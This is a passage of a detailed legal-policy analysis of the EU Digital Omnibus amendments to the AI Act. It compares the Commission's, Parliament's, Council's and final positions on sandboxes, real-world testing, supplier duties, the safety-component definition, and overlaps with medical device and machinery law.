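Under the original Act, every member state needed at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026. Parliament did not propose to change that date. The Council asked for 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin, and the final law sets the deadline at 2 August 2027. This delay helps governments rather than companies. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a provider of recruitment software there will have four months to use it before the provider's duties start.

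The other changes to sandboxes are modest. The sandbox plan must now include the plan for any real-world tests, so a company does not have to agree on the two plans separately. Parliament wanted the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Board to take part in any EU-level sandbox that the AI Office sets up. The final law requires the competent data protection authorities to take part in any sandbox where a system processes personal data, but it does not mention the Board.

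Companies can also test AI systems outside a sandbox, on real users in real conditions. Article 60 originally allowed this only for high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III. The Commission proposed adding products under Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, and Parliament accepted its wording unchanged. But Parliament's position also emptied Section A, so the extension would have applied to no products. In the final law, most product laws stay in Section A, so the extension does cover products under those laws.

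A provider may run these tests at any time before sale, alone or with a future customer. The main safeguards come from the original Act:

- An authority must approve the testing plan, though 30 days of silence generally count as approval.
- A test may last six months, and the provider may extend it by another six.
- Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
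- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Other laws on testing continue to apply, so a maker of medical devices does not escape the rules on clinical studies.

For products under Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, the Commission proposed a separate Article 60a. Member states could sign voluntary agreements with the Commission that set the conditions for tests. The only paragraphs of Article 60 that would apply automatically are the three on the timing of tests, the right to withdraw and the provider's liability for damage. Parliament accepted this almost unchanged. The European Commission's table shows that the Council replaced the agreements with national frameworks and added most of Article 60's other safeguards, including informed consent, time limits and the reporting of serious incidents.

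Article 60a took longer to settle than most of the proposal. On 17 April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) reported agreement with Parliament on most elements and circulated a revised text of the article.

The final version lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that does must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must require a testing plan agreed with the responsible authority, clear accountability arrangements, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also include most of the safeguards in Article 60, but not the rule that the system's decisions must be reversible. The omission is understandable because some decisions, such as a train's emergency stop, cannot be reversed, but it removes a protection in a sector where a wrong decision can cause serious physical harm.

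The value of Article 60a will vary from country to country. A carmaker may be able to test an automated driving system in one member state but find no framework for testing it in another. The sector's own rules on testing still apply, except where they would prevent the tests that Article 60a is meant to allow. By contrast, products under Section B can use sandboxes only once the EU has written the AI requirements into the laws for those products.

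### Notified bodies and monitoring after sale

An organisation that already certifies medical devices or lifts (a notified body) will eventually need a further designation under the AI Act to assess high-risk AI. The Commission proposed a single application and assessment for both designations. Parliament deleted this paragraph, Article 28(8), while the Council kept and expanded it. The paragraph applied only to notified bodies working under Section A, the list Parliament was emptying, so Parliament probably had no objection to the procedure itself. The European Commission's table also links the paragraph to the wider dispute over the two lists.

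The final law allows the joint procedure only where the product law in question also provides for one. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and this change is unconditional. Manufacturers benefit if more notified bodies become available and the wait for an assessment gets shorter, but the changes do not reduce their own paperwork.

Providers benefit more directly from a change to monitoring. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse information on how its high-risk system performs after sale, following a written plan. Under the original Act, the Commission was to set a binding template for that plan. The final law replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, so a manufacturer that already tracks product faults can adapt its procedures instead of rebuilding them around a standard form.

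The plan remains compulsory and forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission's guidance is due only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, so a company that would have been willing to use a standard form may have to design its own plan before the template is available.

Some deployers, such as public bodies and banks that check creditworthiness, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Many of them must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. To reduce duplication, Parliament wanted to require them to refer to the relevant parts of the GDPR assessment, or copy them, in the fundamental rights assessment. The final law allows this but does not require it, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire that makes the references possible.

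Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text received a short extension for marking their output as artificial. For systems already on the market, the Commission proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027 and Parliament proposed 2 November 2026. The final law set it at 2 December 2026.

### More help from suppliers

Parliament also wanted some companies to do more. Many firms that sell high-risk systems do not build all of the technology themselves. If a company adapts a general text-analysis program to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The company may know little about the program's training data or weaknesses, and it cannot write proper technical documentation without the original developer's help.

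The original Act already required that developer to cooperate and to provide the necessary information and technical access. Parliament asked for a more precise duty, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed. The final version of Article 25(2) specifies that, where relevant, the developer must:

- supply technical documentation detailed enough to assess whether the system complies
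- inform the new provider of known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is large because any software company can put that restriction in its standard terms, and a customer who changes the system anyway has no claim to help under this provision. Parliament's own text contained a similar exception.

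Parliament had also wanted the duty to cover providers of general-purpose AI models when other companies build those models into high-risk systems. This would have helped a start-up whose recruitment tool runs on a language model from a much larger company. The final Article 25(2) leaves these providers out, but Article 25(4) now requires suppliers of AI models to sign a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, technical access and other assistance it needs in order to comply. None of the three institutions' opening positions included this change, which first appears in the draft agreement of May 2026, so it looks like a compromise reached in the talks.

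A written agreement is weaker than a fixed list of duties because its content depends partly on bargaining power, and a start-up with ten employees has little when negotiating with the developer of a leading model. The law still requires the agreement to enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, so their developers cannot avoid the duty by publishing them under an open licence.

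The final law also adds breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the offences listed in Article 99(4), so a supplier that refuses to cooperate now risks the same maximum fine as a provider that neglects its duties for high-risk systems.

### Cuts, clarifications and restored duties

The table shows how the main measures changed between the proposal and the final law.

| Measure | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final law |
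|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Open to all providers and deployers where necessary | Strict test for providers of high-risk systems; harm threshold for others | Strict test for all; harm threshold outside high-risk providers |
| AI literacy | No duty for companies | Duty to support improvement | Duty to support development |
| Registration of exempt systems | Abolished | Kept | Kept, with two entries fewer |
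| Real-world tests of Section B products | Agreements between member states and the Commission | Same | Optional national frameworks with more safeguards |
| Joint application for notified bodies | Introduced | Deleted | Introduced, where the product law allows |
| Help from original developers | No change | Detailed duty, including for general-purpose models | Detailed duty; written agreements with model suppliers |

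Few of these measures remove work that companies would otherwise have had to do. The clearest cuts are the lower standard for AI literacy, the two deleted registration entries and the end of the binding monitoring template. The literacy change affects by far the most companies, because it applies to those that use AI as well as those that sell it.

The new rules on bias checks and real-world tests let companies do things that the law previously forbade or left uncertain, but a company that has no use for them saves nothing. The rules on combining sandbox and testing plans, or on reusing a data protection assessment, mainly clarify how to avoid duplicate work. A new paragraph on cybersecurity in the AI Act does the same. It repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which high-risk systems that meet that law's conditions also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

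Parliament's main influence was on the duties that survived. Its amendments preserved companies' general duty to train their staff in AI, which the Commission's and the Council's texts would both have ended. Parliament also defended registration and made the duties of original developers more detailed, which gives companies that build on their technology a stronger claim to the information they need.

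## Parliament's plan to take regulated products out of the AI Act's direct duties

Parliament wanted to end the AI Act's direct duties for products that already have their own EU safety laws, whatever the size of the manufacturer. To do this, it moved whole product laws from one list in the Act to another. It also narrowed the term "safety component" so that fewer AI systems inside products would be high-risk. By contrast, the reliefs for small mid-caps and for business in general left the high-risk duties in place.

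### The amendment and the reasons for it

Parliament deleted Section A of Annex I, which lists the laws whose products are directly subject to the high-risk duties, and moved those laws to the end of Section B. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, lists this change as Amendment 44. In the committees' report of 19 March 2026, Amendments 81 and 82 make the change, and Amendment 44 concerns conformity assessment.

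The twelve laws take up thirteen entries because Parliament listed machinery twice, once under the old directive and once under the regulation that replaces it. For toys it listed only the old directive, although another of its amendments would have changed the new 2025 toy regulation. This slip was probably harmless, since in EU law a reference to a repealed law normally counts as a reference to its successor.

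In a new recital, the committees argued that applying the AI Act alongside the product laws could cause overlaps, legal uncertainty and higher costs "without providing additional benefits for the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights". This argument holds only if the product laws already deal with the risks of AI, which is disputed. The recital contains no example of an overlap or estimate of its cost. The rapporteurs' explanatory statement, which summarises their changes, lists "targeted adjustments" on AI literacy, sensitive data, notified bodies, cybersecurity and sandboxes, but does not mention the move.

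DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital technology companies, had asked for the change in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), published in February. It pointed out that the Commission itself had proposed moving medical devices to Section B, in a proposal separate from the Omnibus, and wanted lawmakers to treat comparable product laws the same way. Parliament did so for all twelve laws.

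### How Article 2(2) removes the duties

The legal effect comes from Article 2(2), which limits the parts of the Act that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Under Parliament's text, an AI system that triggers a lift's emergency brake would still be high-risk, because Article 6(1) covers every law in Annex I. But only these provisions of the Act would apply to it:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the system
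- Article 60a, on tests in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the laws that were in Section B from the start
- Articles 110a to 110l, which would amend the laws arriving from Section A
- Articles 111 and 112, on systems already on the market and on reviews of the Act

Article 57, on sandboxes, would apply only once the EU had written the high-risk requirements into the product law.

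Of the provisions on this list, only the new Articles 110a to 110l affect how the lift company must build or certify its AI system. The Act's requirements in Articles 9 to 15, from risk management to cybersecurity, would no longer apply directly. Neither would its rules on quality management systems, conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reporting, its duties for importers and deployers, or its fines for breaching any of these.

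The European Parliament and Council describe Section B similarly in the recitals of the final law. They write that its systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, and that the product laws will take up equivalent requirements "in due course". They wrote this in July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, so the equivalent requirements for cars, trains and aircraft were still only planned.

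Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts high-risk systems under Section B from the Act's bans, its transparency rules and the duty to support staff AI literacy, because it says that "only" the listed articles apply. The original Act had the same wording for cars and aircraft, where this seldom matters, but it would have mattered more for toys. The maker of a talking toy whose AI is not high-risk must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. If the AI were high-risk, the literal text would free the maker from that duty. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court might well reject that reading, but Parliament did not correct the wording.

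The move would also have affected who certifies the product. Article 43(3) makes self-certification of products with high-risk AI depend on AI standards or specifications, and it refers to Section A. With that section empty, a toy maker could have gone back to self-certifying under toy standards alone, without waiting for the delayed AI standards. This might have been the most valuable part of the plan for many manufacturers, but another of Parliament's amendments puts it in doubt.

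### What Parliament put in place of the duties

Parliament did not simply leave the products without AI rules. The "EP Mandate" column of the negotiators' table of 8 May 2026, which records Parliament's position, refers to twelve new articles, 110a to 110l. Each would have amended one of the product laws from Section A, including the new regulations on machinery and toys. The wording is nearly identical in all twelve, and it has three main parts:

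- The Commission may adopt delegated acts changing the law's safety requirements, in order to follow technical progress or international developments or to deal with emerging risks.
- For high-risk AI, the "relevant requirements" in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" under the product law.
- When the Commission adopts delegated acts or common specifications for products with high-risk AI, it must take those requirements and the relevant harmonised standards into account. It may not go beyond what the AI Act requires.

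A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it, and that Parliament or the Council can block. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission writes itself, usually because no suitable standard exists.

Parliament's position allowed the Commission to adopt delegated acts but did not require it to, and set no deadline for them. By contrast, it required guidance on monitoring plans by 2 February 2027. The Commission could therefore have lawfully amended the rules for medical devices years before those for lifts, and left those for cableways unchanged.

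The Commission's duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account would also have begun only when it decided to act. Such a duty normally obliges an authority to consider something and to be able to show that it did. If the Commission had written rules for AI in toys without looking at the AI Act, a court could have annulled them. If it had considered the Act's rule on training data and given reasons for choosing a weaker one for toys, a court would probably have accepted that. The upper limit was firmer. The Commission "shall not go beyond" the AI Act, so it could not have exceeded the Act's requirements, even for a new risk that the Act had not foreseen.

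All this would matter less if the "shall be deemed" sentence took effect without a delegated act, and its unconditional wording suggests that it would. The sentence would have turned Articles 8 to 15 into requirements of each product law, probably from 2 August 2028, when Article 6(1) begins to classify products as high-risk. A lift manufacturer would then have had to meet the same technical requirements as before, but under the lift law. This goes further than the older rules for Section B products such as cars and aircraft, for which the Commission only has to take the requirements into account.

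There are reasons to doubt this reading. Parliament put the sentence inside a paragraph about delegated acts. Its recital describes the requirements as essential, then says that "for this purpose" the Commission should be able to adopt delegated acts, which suggests that the requirements need those acts to work. Some product laws also use different terms. The Medical Device Regulation has "general safety and performance requirements", and the directive on radio equipment has "essential requirements". A manufacturer could argue that being an "essential health and safety requirement" has no consequences under a law that does not use that category. The text also does not explain which of the requirements are "relevant" to a given product, or who decides.

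The uncertainty extends to self-certification, which depends on harmonised standards covering all of a product law's safety requirements. If those requirements came to include AI requirements, a toy maker with no AI standards to follow would again need a notified body, so stronger protection in Parliament's text would mean less relief for manufacturers.

Even on the stronger reading, the new articles cover only part of the high-risk regime, namely the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 8 to 15. Parliament did not transfer any of the duties of companies and users, which begin at Article 16. These include the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, suppliers' duty to cooperate, and everything the Act requires of deployers.

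### Parliament's description of the change

After the committee vote of 18 March, the European Parliament said that the Act's obligations "can be less stringent" for products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys, and that the Commission should close any gaps by updating the product laws. In *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members before the plenary vote, Niestadt (2026) wrote that the committees' report "lightens the regulatory burden" for AI in regulated products.

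Parliament's Article 2(2) would have ended nearly all of a manufacturer's obligations under the AI Act and left it to other laws to replace them. The phrase "less stringent" suggests instead that the manufacturer would keep those obligations in a milder form, as companies do with AI literacy. The announcement also gives the impression that the Commission would have to close the gaps, but the amendments only allowed it to.

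The Council's presidency wrote that sectors such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery "would be largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future (Council of the European Union, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The presidency was arguing against the plan, and its summary does not mention the sentence that would have made Articles 8 to 15 part of the product laws. "Largely exempted" is accurate for the duties of companies and deployers. It is also accurate for the technical requirements if that sentence needed delegated acts to take effect, but too strong if it did not.

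IPN offers manufacturers a third version, in which "only relevant AI Act provisions apply directly". This follows Parliament's recital, under which AI in these products remains subject to the Act "where relevant". But a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(2) contains a closed list.

### Example: software that flags strokes

Suppose a company sells software that examines brain scans and alerts a radiologist to possible strokes. The software is itself a medical device, and the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess it before sale. It therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk, under the 2024 Act and under Parliament's text alike. The duties differ as follows:

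| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 9 to 15) | Direct duties | No direct duties; possibly requirements under the Medical Device Regulation |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Required, but the company may merge it with the system for medical devices | Only the system for medical devices |
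| Assessment before sale (Article 43) | The notified body checks the AI requirements together with the device | The notified body checks them only as far as they are part of medical device law |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Required, but the company may merge it with monitoring of the device | Only monitoring under medical device law |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Breaches of fundamental rights, in addition to the reports required for devices | Only the reports required for devices |
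| Duties of the hospital (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor it and keep its logs | None under the AI Act |
| Maximum fine for a large company (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Only national penalties under medical device law |

If the company trained the software mostly on scans of older patients, the software might miss strokes in younger ones. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to examine whether its data suit the patients hospitals will use the software on, look for biases and deal with gaps. Under Parliament's text, a notified body could insist on the same examination if Article 10 had become part of the Medical Device Regulation. Otherwise, until the Commission adopted a delegated act, it could demand only the clinical evidence and risk management that the regulation already required.

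The hospital's position is clearer, because Parliament's text does not transfer the hospital's duties under any reading. Under the 2024 Act, the hospital must assign oversight of the software to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the software missed a stroke, those logs could help show whether it had failed to raise an alert or a doctor had overlooked one. Parliament's plan would have ended both duties, and the Commission could not have restored them by changing the safety requirements for devices, because those requirements bind manufacturers.

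How the company markets the software could also matter. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software sold for deciding which patient a doctor sees first might also be high-risk under that annex. Parliament's Article 2(2) refers only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), and leaves open which duties apply to a device that is high-risk under both provisions. The company could argue that only the short list of provisions applies, while an authority could argue that all the duties for Annex III uses still apply.

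The final law keeps medical devices in Section A, so the AI Act's duties will apply directly to the software from 2 August 2028, except where the Commission limits them because medical device law already gives equivalent protection. The March amendments have no legal force. The European Parliament (2026) replaced them with the negotiated text on 16 June.

### A narrower "safety component"

Stroke software is a product in its own right, but AI inside a lift, a boiler or a toy is usually a component, and it is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the original Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act did not explain what a safety function was, so a cautious manufacturer might have treated almost any AI in a lift as a safety component.

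The committees kept this definition and added a condition to Article 6(1). The AI system would have to be a safety component "whose functioning is necessary to ensure" that the product or AI system complies with EU safety requirements. A new Article 6(1a) would have excluded functions that serve only to help the user, improve performance or efficiency, automate a task, add convenience or check aspects of quality unrelated to safety. The exclusion would have covered only functions whose failure would not directly create risks to health or safety.

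The narrower definition mattered even though Parliament was also removing the category's direct duties. The product laws would have had to take up the AI requirements only for high-risk systems, so a component outside the definition would have escaped those requirements too. The narrower definition could also survive if the Council rejected the move to Section B, which is roughly what happened.

The final law changes the definition itself, in Article 3(14). It keeps both of the original alternatives and clarifies that, under the first, a component has a safety function if its purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. Under the recital, the provider determines that purpose. The recital also includes most of Parliament's list of excluded functions and its point that AI does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

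Lawmakers present the new definition as a clarification. The Council of the European Union had said more openly in April that its own draft aimed "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk".

The two versions often lead to the same result, but not always:

| AI component | Parliament's amendment | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler feature that learns when a household wants hot water | Not a safety component | Not a safety component, if its failure endangers nobody |
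| Camera on a bottling machine that rejects crooked labels | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |
| Emergency brake control that a lift needs to meet its safety requirements | Safety component | Safety component |
| Additional brake control in a lift that would comply without it | Probably outside the high-risk category | Safety component |

The main difference, as the last case shows, is that Parliament's test was whether the product needs the AI to comply with the law, while the final law's test is the AI's purpose. If a lift already has a mechanical brake that meets every requirement, it does not need an additional AI system that stops the car earlier in order to comply, so Parliament's condition would exclude that system. The final law includes it because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Passengers and mechanics may also come to rely on it. Manufacturers could object that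 the final law penalises a company for adding a safety feature nobody required, which Parliament's version would have avoided.

A quality-control camera is harder to classify if it looks for cracked bottles instead of crooked labels. A cracked bottle can injure a customer, so the camera arguably serves to prevent harm to people and falls outside the exclusion for aspects unrelated to safety. But the camera does not make the bottling machine safer for its operators. Parliament's condition would probably exclude the camera, because the machine can comply with machinery law without it. The final definition requires a safety function "for that product" but describes that function as preventing risks to persons in general, so it could be read to include or exclude the camera.

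Two parts of the final law can conflict over convenience features. The list of excluded functions suggests that a feature meant only for comfort or efficiency is not high-risk, but the second half of the definition covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. Suppose the boiler feature can also open the gas valve, and a fault could leave gas flowing without a flame. The second half of the definition would then cover the feature, even though it is meant for convenience and has no safety function.

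This feature is better read as a safety component. The two halves of Article 3(14) are joined by "or", so a dangerous failure is enough. The recital excludes convenience features only from the notion of a safety function, which it explains at length without discussing failures. On this reading, a manufacturer cannot rely on the label "convenience" and must work out what happens when the feature fails, which gives companies less of the legal certainty they wanted from the change. The opposite reading would let a provider remove a dangerous component from the high-risk category by describing its purpose as comfort.

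The exclusion in Parliament's own text did not cover features whose failure directly creates a risk, but a condition Parliament added weakened that protection. The exclusion would not have applied to the boiler feature, because its failure creates such a risk. The feature could still have fallen outside the high-risk category because the boiler does not need it to comply with safety law.

The final law also changes how the other condition of Article 6(1), the outside check before sale, applies to radio equipment. A manufacturer may need a check by a notified body for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because its device might interfere with other signals. Under the original wording, that check could still count towards classifying an AI component as high-risk. Under a rule in the new paragraphs 1a to 1c of Article 6, a check required only for such reasons no longer leads to high-risk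 status.

This removes an accidental burden, but it can also exclude components that matter for safety. For example, a baby monitor might use AI to detect when a child stops breathing normally. If the monitor is not a medical device and needs an outside check only because of its radio signal, it can avoid high-risk status even though a missed alarm could be fatal.

The new definition in Article 3(14) also affects systems outside the product laws, because it applies to Annex III, which covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A utility now has a stronger case that its software for reducing pumping costs is not high-risk, unless a failure of the software could endanger people or property.

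## Whether product safety laws already cover the risks of AI

Parliament argued for moving product laws to Section B on the grounds that a second set of rules for the same product adds cost but no protection. This is true where the product law already contains an equally strong version of the AI Act's requirement. Where it doesn't, removing the AI Act's requirement leaves a gap until someone writes a replacement. Even when the requirements don't overlap, a manufacturer can end up duplicating work if it has to prove different things in separate files and to separate assessors. Coordinating the procedures would reduce that work without removing any rules.

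### The manufacturers' case

Companies that make medical devices with AI usually need a notified body's approval before sale. They already run a risk management process and a quality management system, collect clinical evidence that the device works, and monitor for problems after sale. The AI Act adds its own rules on all of these except clinical evidence. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics of Parliament's plan, describes the result as two procedures that overlap in substance but remain legally distinct. It argues that makers of industrial robots face the same problem under machinery law.

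Many industry groups shared this view. In March, the medical technology association MedTech Europe signed a letter with DIGITALEUROPE and 44 other groups (MedTech Europe, *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus*, 2026). They warned that "overlapping, and potentially conflicting, documentation and conformity assessments" could delay certification (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026).

A shortage of notified bodies adds to the problem. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices plan to seek designation under the AI Act, according to their association, TEAM-NB, which DIGITALEUROPE cites. A company whose notified body does not apply may have to hire a second one. Standards are also lacking. One committee is writing general AI standards separately from the committees for products such as toys or pacemakers, and DIGITALEUROPE expects those standards to cover only part of the AI Act's requirements.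 DIGITALEUROPE would rather let each sector's committees adapt the AI standards to their products.

This view had support outside industry. The Commission had proposed moving medical devices to Section B, and Kokalari's objection to punishing companies for adding AI to safe products rests on the assumption that existing law already makes those products safe.

### The reply that AI brings different risks

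Official guidance on medical devices at least partly contradicts that assumption. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national authorities on device law, published it in June 2025 with the endorsement of the European Artificial Intelligence Board. According to the MDCG (2025), device law deals with the risks of software but does "not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The guidance is not binding, and device law can cover such risks without naming them, because a general duty to make a device safe also covers injuries that its AI causes.

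The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relies on the MDCG's statement. Its 32 signatories include organisations of doctors and hospitals, consumer groups and testing bodies. The letter also cites the new toy regulation, whose recitals refer to the AI Act's high-risk category for toys with AI safety components. The toy regulation therefore depends on the AI Act for some of the protection it was supposed to duplicate.

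TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of German testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replied that this "describes the status quo, not the merger's outcome", since the Commission would write AI requirements into the product laws after the transfer. This is a fair defence of the plan, but it weakens the argument about double work because it implies that most product laws do not yet contain those requirements.

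The critics and DIGITALEUROPE also disagreed about how long the additions would take. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the testing industry's association predicted a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE itself expected almost no delay beyond the one the Omnibus already granted. Both sides have a financial interest, because manufacturers pay testing companies for the assessments.

In recital 37 of the final law, the European Parliament and Council largely agree with the critics. They name bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency as risks inherent to AI. They write that the AI Act addresses these risks and so complements the product laws "without duplicating them".

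This claim is too strong. Makers of ordinary software also have to deal with poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. According to Recital 5, a product law may already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and Recital 42 states that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps".

### Medical devices

The table compares the Medical Device Regulation and the Machinery Regulation with the AI Act. It covers only health and safety, because neither product law imposes a general duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

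| AI Act requirement | Medical Device Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Equal | Partial |
| Training, validation and testing data (Article 10) | Partial | None on data quality |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Partial | Partial |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | None | Partial |
| Transparency and instructions (Article 13) | Partial | Partial |
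| Human oversight (Article 14) | Partial | Partial |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Equal on accuracy, partial on robustness | Partial |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Partial | Partial |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Partial | None for many manufacturers |

Medical device law and the AI Act are most alike on risk management, which both require as a continuous process throughout the product's life. Both define risk in almost the same words, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, although DIGITALEUROPE objects that their concepts of risk differ. The laws differ more in how they treat remaining risk, which device law weighs against the medical benefit to the patient.

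Medical device law is arguably stricter than the AI Act on accuracy. It requires manufacturers to show through a clinical evaluation that their software gives accurate, reliable and clinically relevant results. The AI Act requires testing against preset thresholds but no clinical evidence, though a well-planned clinical study could often supply the results for both laws.

Device law only partly covers training data. It mainly requires evidence about the finished product, gathered from a representative group of patients. Article 10 of the AI Act also regulates the data used to train the model. A clinical study can reveal that software misses strokes in younger patients only if enough of them take part, and even then it may not show why. Examining the training scans could reveal the problem before the study begins. The MDCG expects training data to represent the intended patients and cites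 device law in support, so careful manufacturers probably do some of this work already.

Logging is the clearest gap in device law. Device law makes products traceable through registration and a unique identifier, while Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system to record events automatically as it runs. An authority can use the identifier to find the hospitals that use a faulty product, but it needs the log to find out what the software did with a particular patient's scan.

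The other requirements overlap in part:

- **Documentation:** Both laws require a detailed technical file. The AI Act adds information on data governance and on the computing resources used in development.
- **Transparency:** Device law requires clear information on a product's purpose, operation and limits. The AI Act also requires a design that lets users interpret the system's output.
- **Cybersecurity:** The MDCG's separate guidance on cybersecurity notes that device law requires protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act adds threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns.
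- **Quality management:** Device manufacturers already need a quality management system. For the AI Act, they must add procedures for data, record-keeping and human oversight.

Makers of medical devices cannot use the shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act, because that law excludes their products. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would explicitly add cybersecurity to the general safety requirements for devices. This could increase the overlap with the AI Act.

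The human oversight requirement shows why general AI rules need adapting to each product. Medical device law requires safe design and precautions against user error, but the AI Act makes human oversight a separate requirement. In its guidance, the MDCG warns against applying this requirement mechanically. For example, while a highly autonomous surgical robot is carrying out a critical step, its software should not let a person intervene in a way that endangers the patient. This supports the manufacturers' wish for sector-specific rules, although the guidance resolves the problem while keeping the AI Act's requirement.

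### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023, is presumably TÜV AI.Lab's one exception, because it has rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment the hazards they can foresee as the machine's behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

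Under these rules, a self-evolving machine must, where relevant, communicate to its operators what it is about to do and why. This is more direct than Article 13 of the AI Act, which relies mainly on written instructions and a design that makes the output understandable. Autonomous mobile machines must also, where relevant, let a supervisor monitor them remotely. Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks that could create a hazard.

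The regulation also requires self-evolving systems to record data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year, but solely to prove compliance if an authority asks. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague, leaving the driver with no record of why. Machinery law may well require such a record, but it does not give the driver access to it.

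These rules may also apply to fewer systems than they first appear to. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes a machine that keeps learning, and many safety systems use a model that stays fixed after training. If the term excludes fixed models, the general safety rules still apply to them, but most of the rules written with AI in mind do not.

Machinery law has no equivalent of the training data standards in Article 10 of the AI Act. For some autonomous machines, the technical file must describe the data and the testing, but the law does not require the data to be representative. Suppose a forklift's camera recognises people in bright jackets but misses those in dark ones. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to prevent the forklift from hitting people, while the AI Act also requires the manufacturer to examine the system's training images.

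Checking a camera system's training data provides evidence that tests of the finished machine cannot, because the system will encounter far more combinations of light, clothing and movement than anyone can test. This is the best argument for keeping a separate rule on data even where a product law already requires manufacturers to prevent the same accident. A manufacturer could reply that the law should set only the required result and let it choose how to achieve it. That approach works well for a guard rail, which an engineer can test against a known force.

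The complaint about two quality systems applies less to machinery than to medical devices. Machinery law requires a full quality management system only if the manufacturer chooses an assessment procedure based on one, so for many machinery makers the AI Act's system would be a new obligation rather than a duplicate.

Even the lawmakers who moved machinery to Section B did not treat the existing machinery rules as sufficient. The Commission must add AI requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on, among other things, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

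### The original tools against double work

The AI Act of 2024 already allowed manufacturers under Section A to combine much of the work:

| Provision | What the manufacturer may combine |
|---|---|
| Article 8(2) | Testing, reporting and documentation |
| Article 9(10) | Management of AI risks and other product risks |
| Article 11(2) | All technical documentation, in a single set |
| Article 17(3) | Quality management for AI and for the product |
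| Article 43(3) | Assessment of the AI and of the product |
| Article 72(4) | Monitoring of the AI and of the product after sale, if protection is equivalent |

For the stroke software, that can mean one notified body, one technical file and one quality management system. The MDCG confirms that the usual sampling rules still apply under the AI Act, so for devices in the middle risk classes, the notified body reviews only the files of representative products.

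DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), its response to the political agreement in May, nevertheless welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" for machinery and put the saving for a typical SME at up to €600,000. Its earlier Q&A is inconsistent on this point, claiming in one answer that manufacturers cannot merge the two procedures but acknowledging in another that Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the product assessment. The notified body BSI (2026) also says the AI assessment follows the product law's procedure.

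DIGITALEUROPE argues more convincingly that companies still face two sets of requirements when the assessment procedures are combined. Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to the product assessment in full, even where they overlap with those of the product law. If both laws require the same evidence but word the requirement differently, the company must explain how its evidence satisfies each law, and the assessor must check both explanations.

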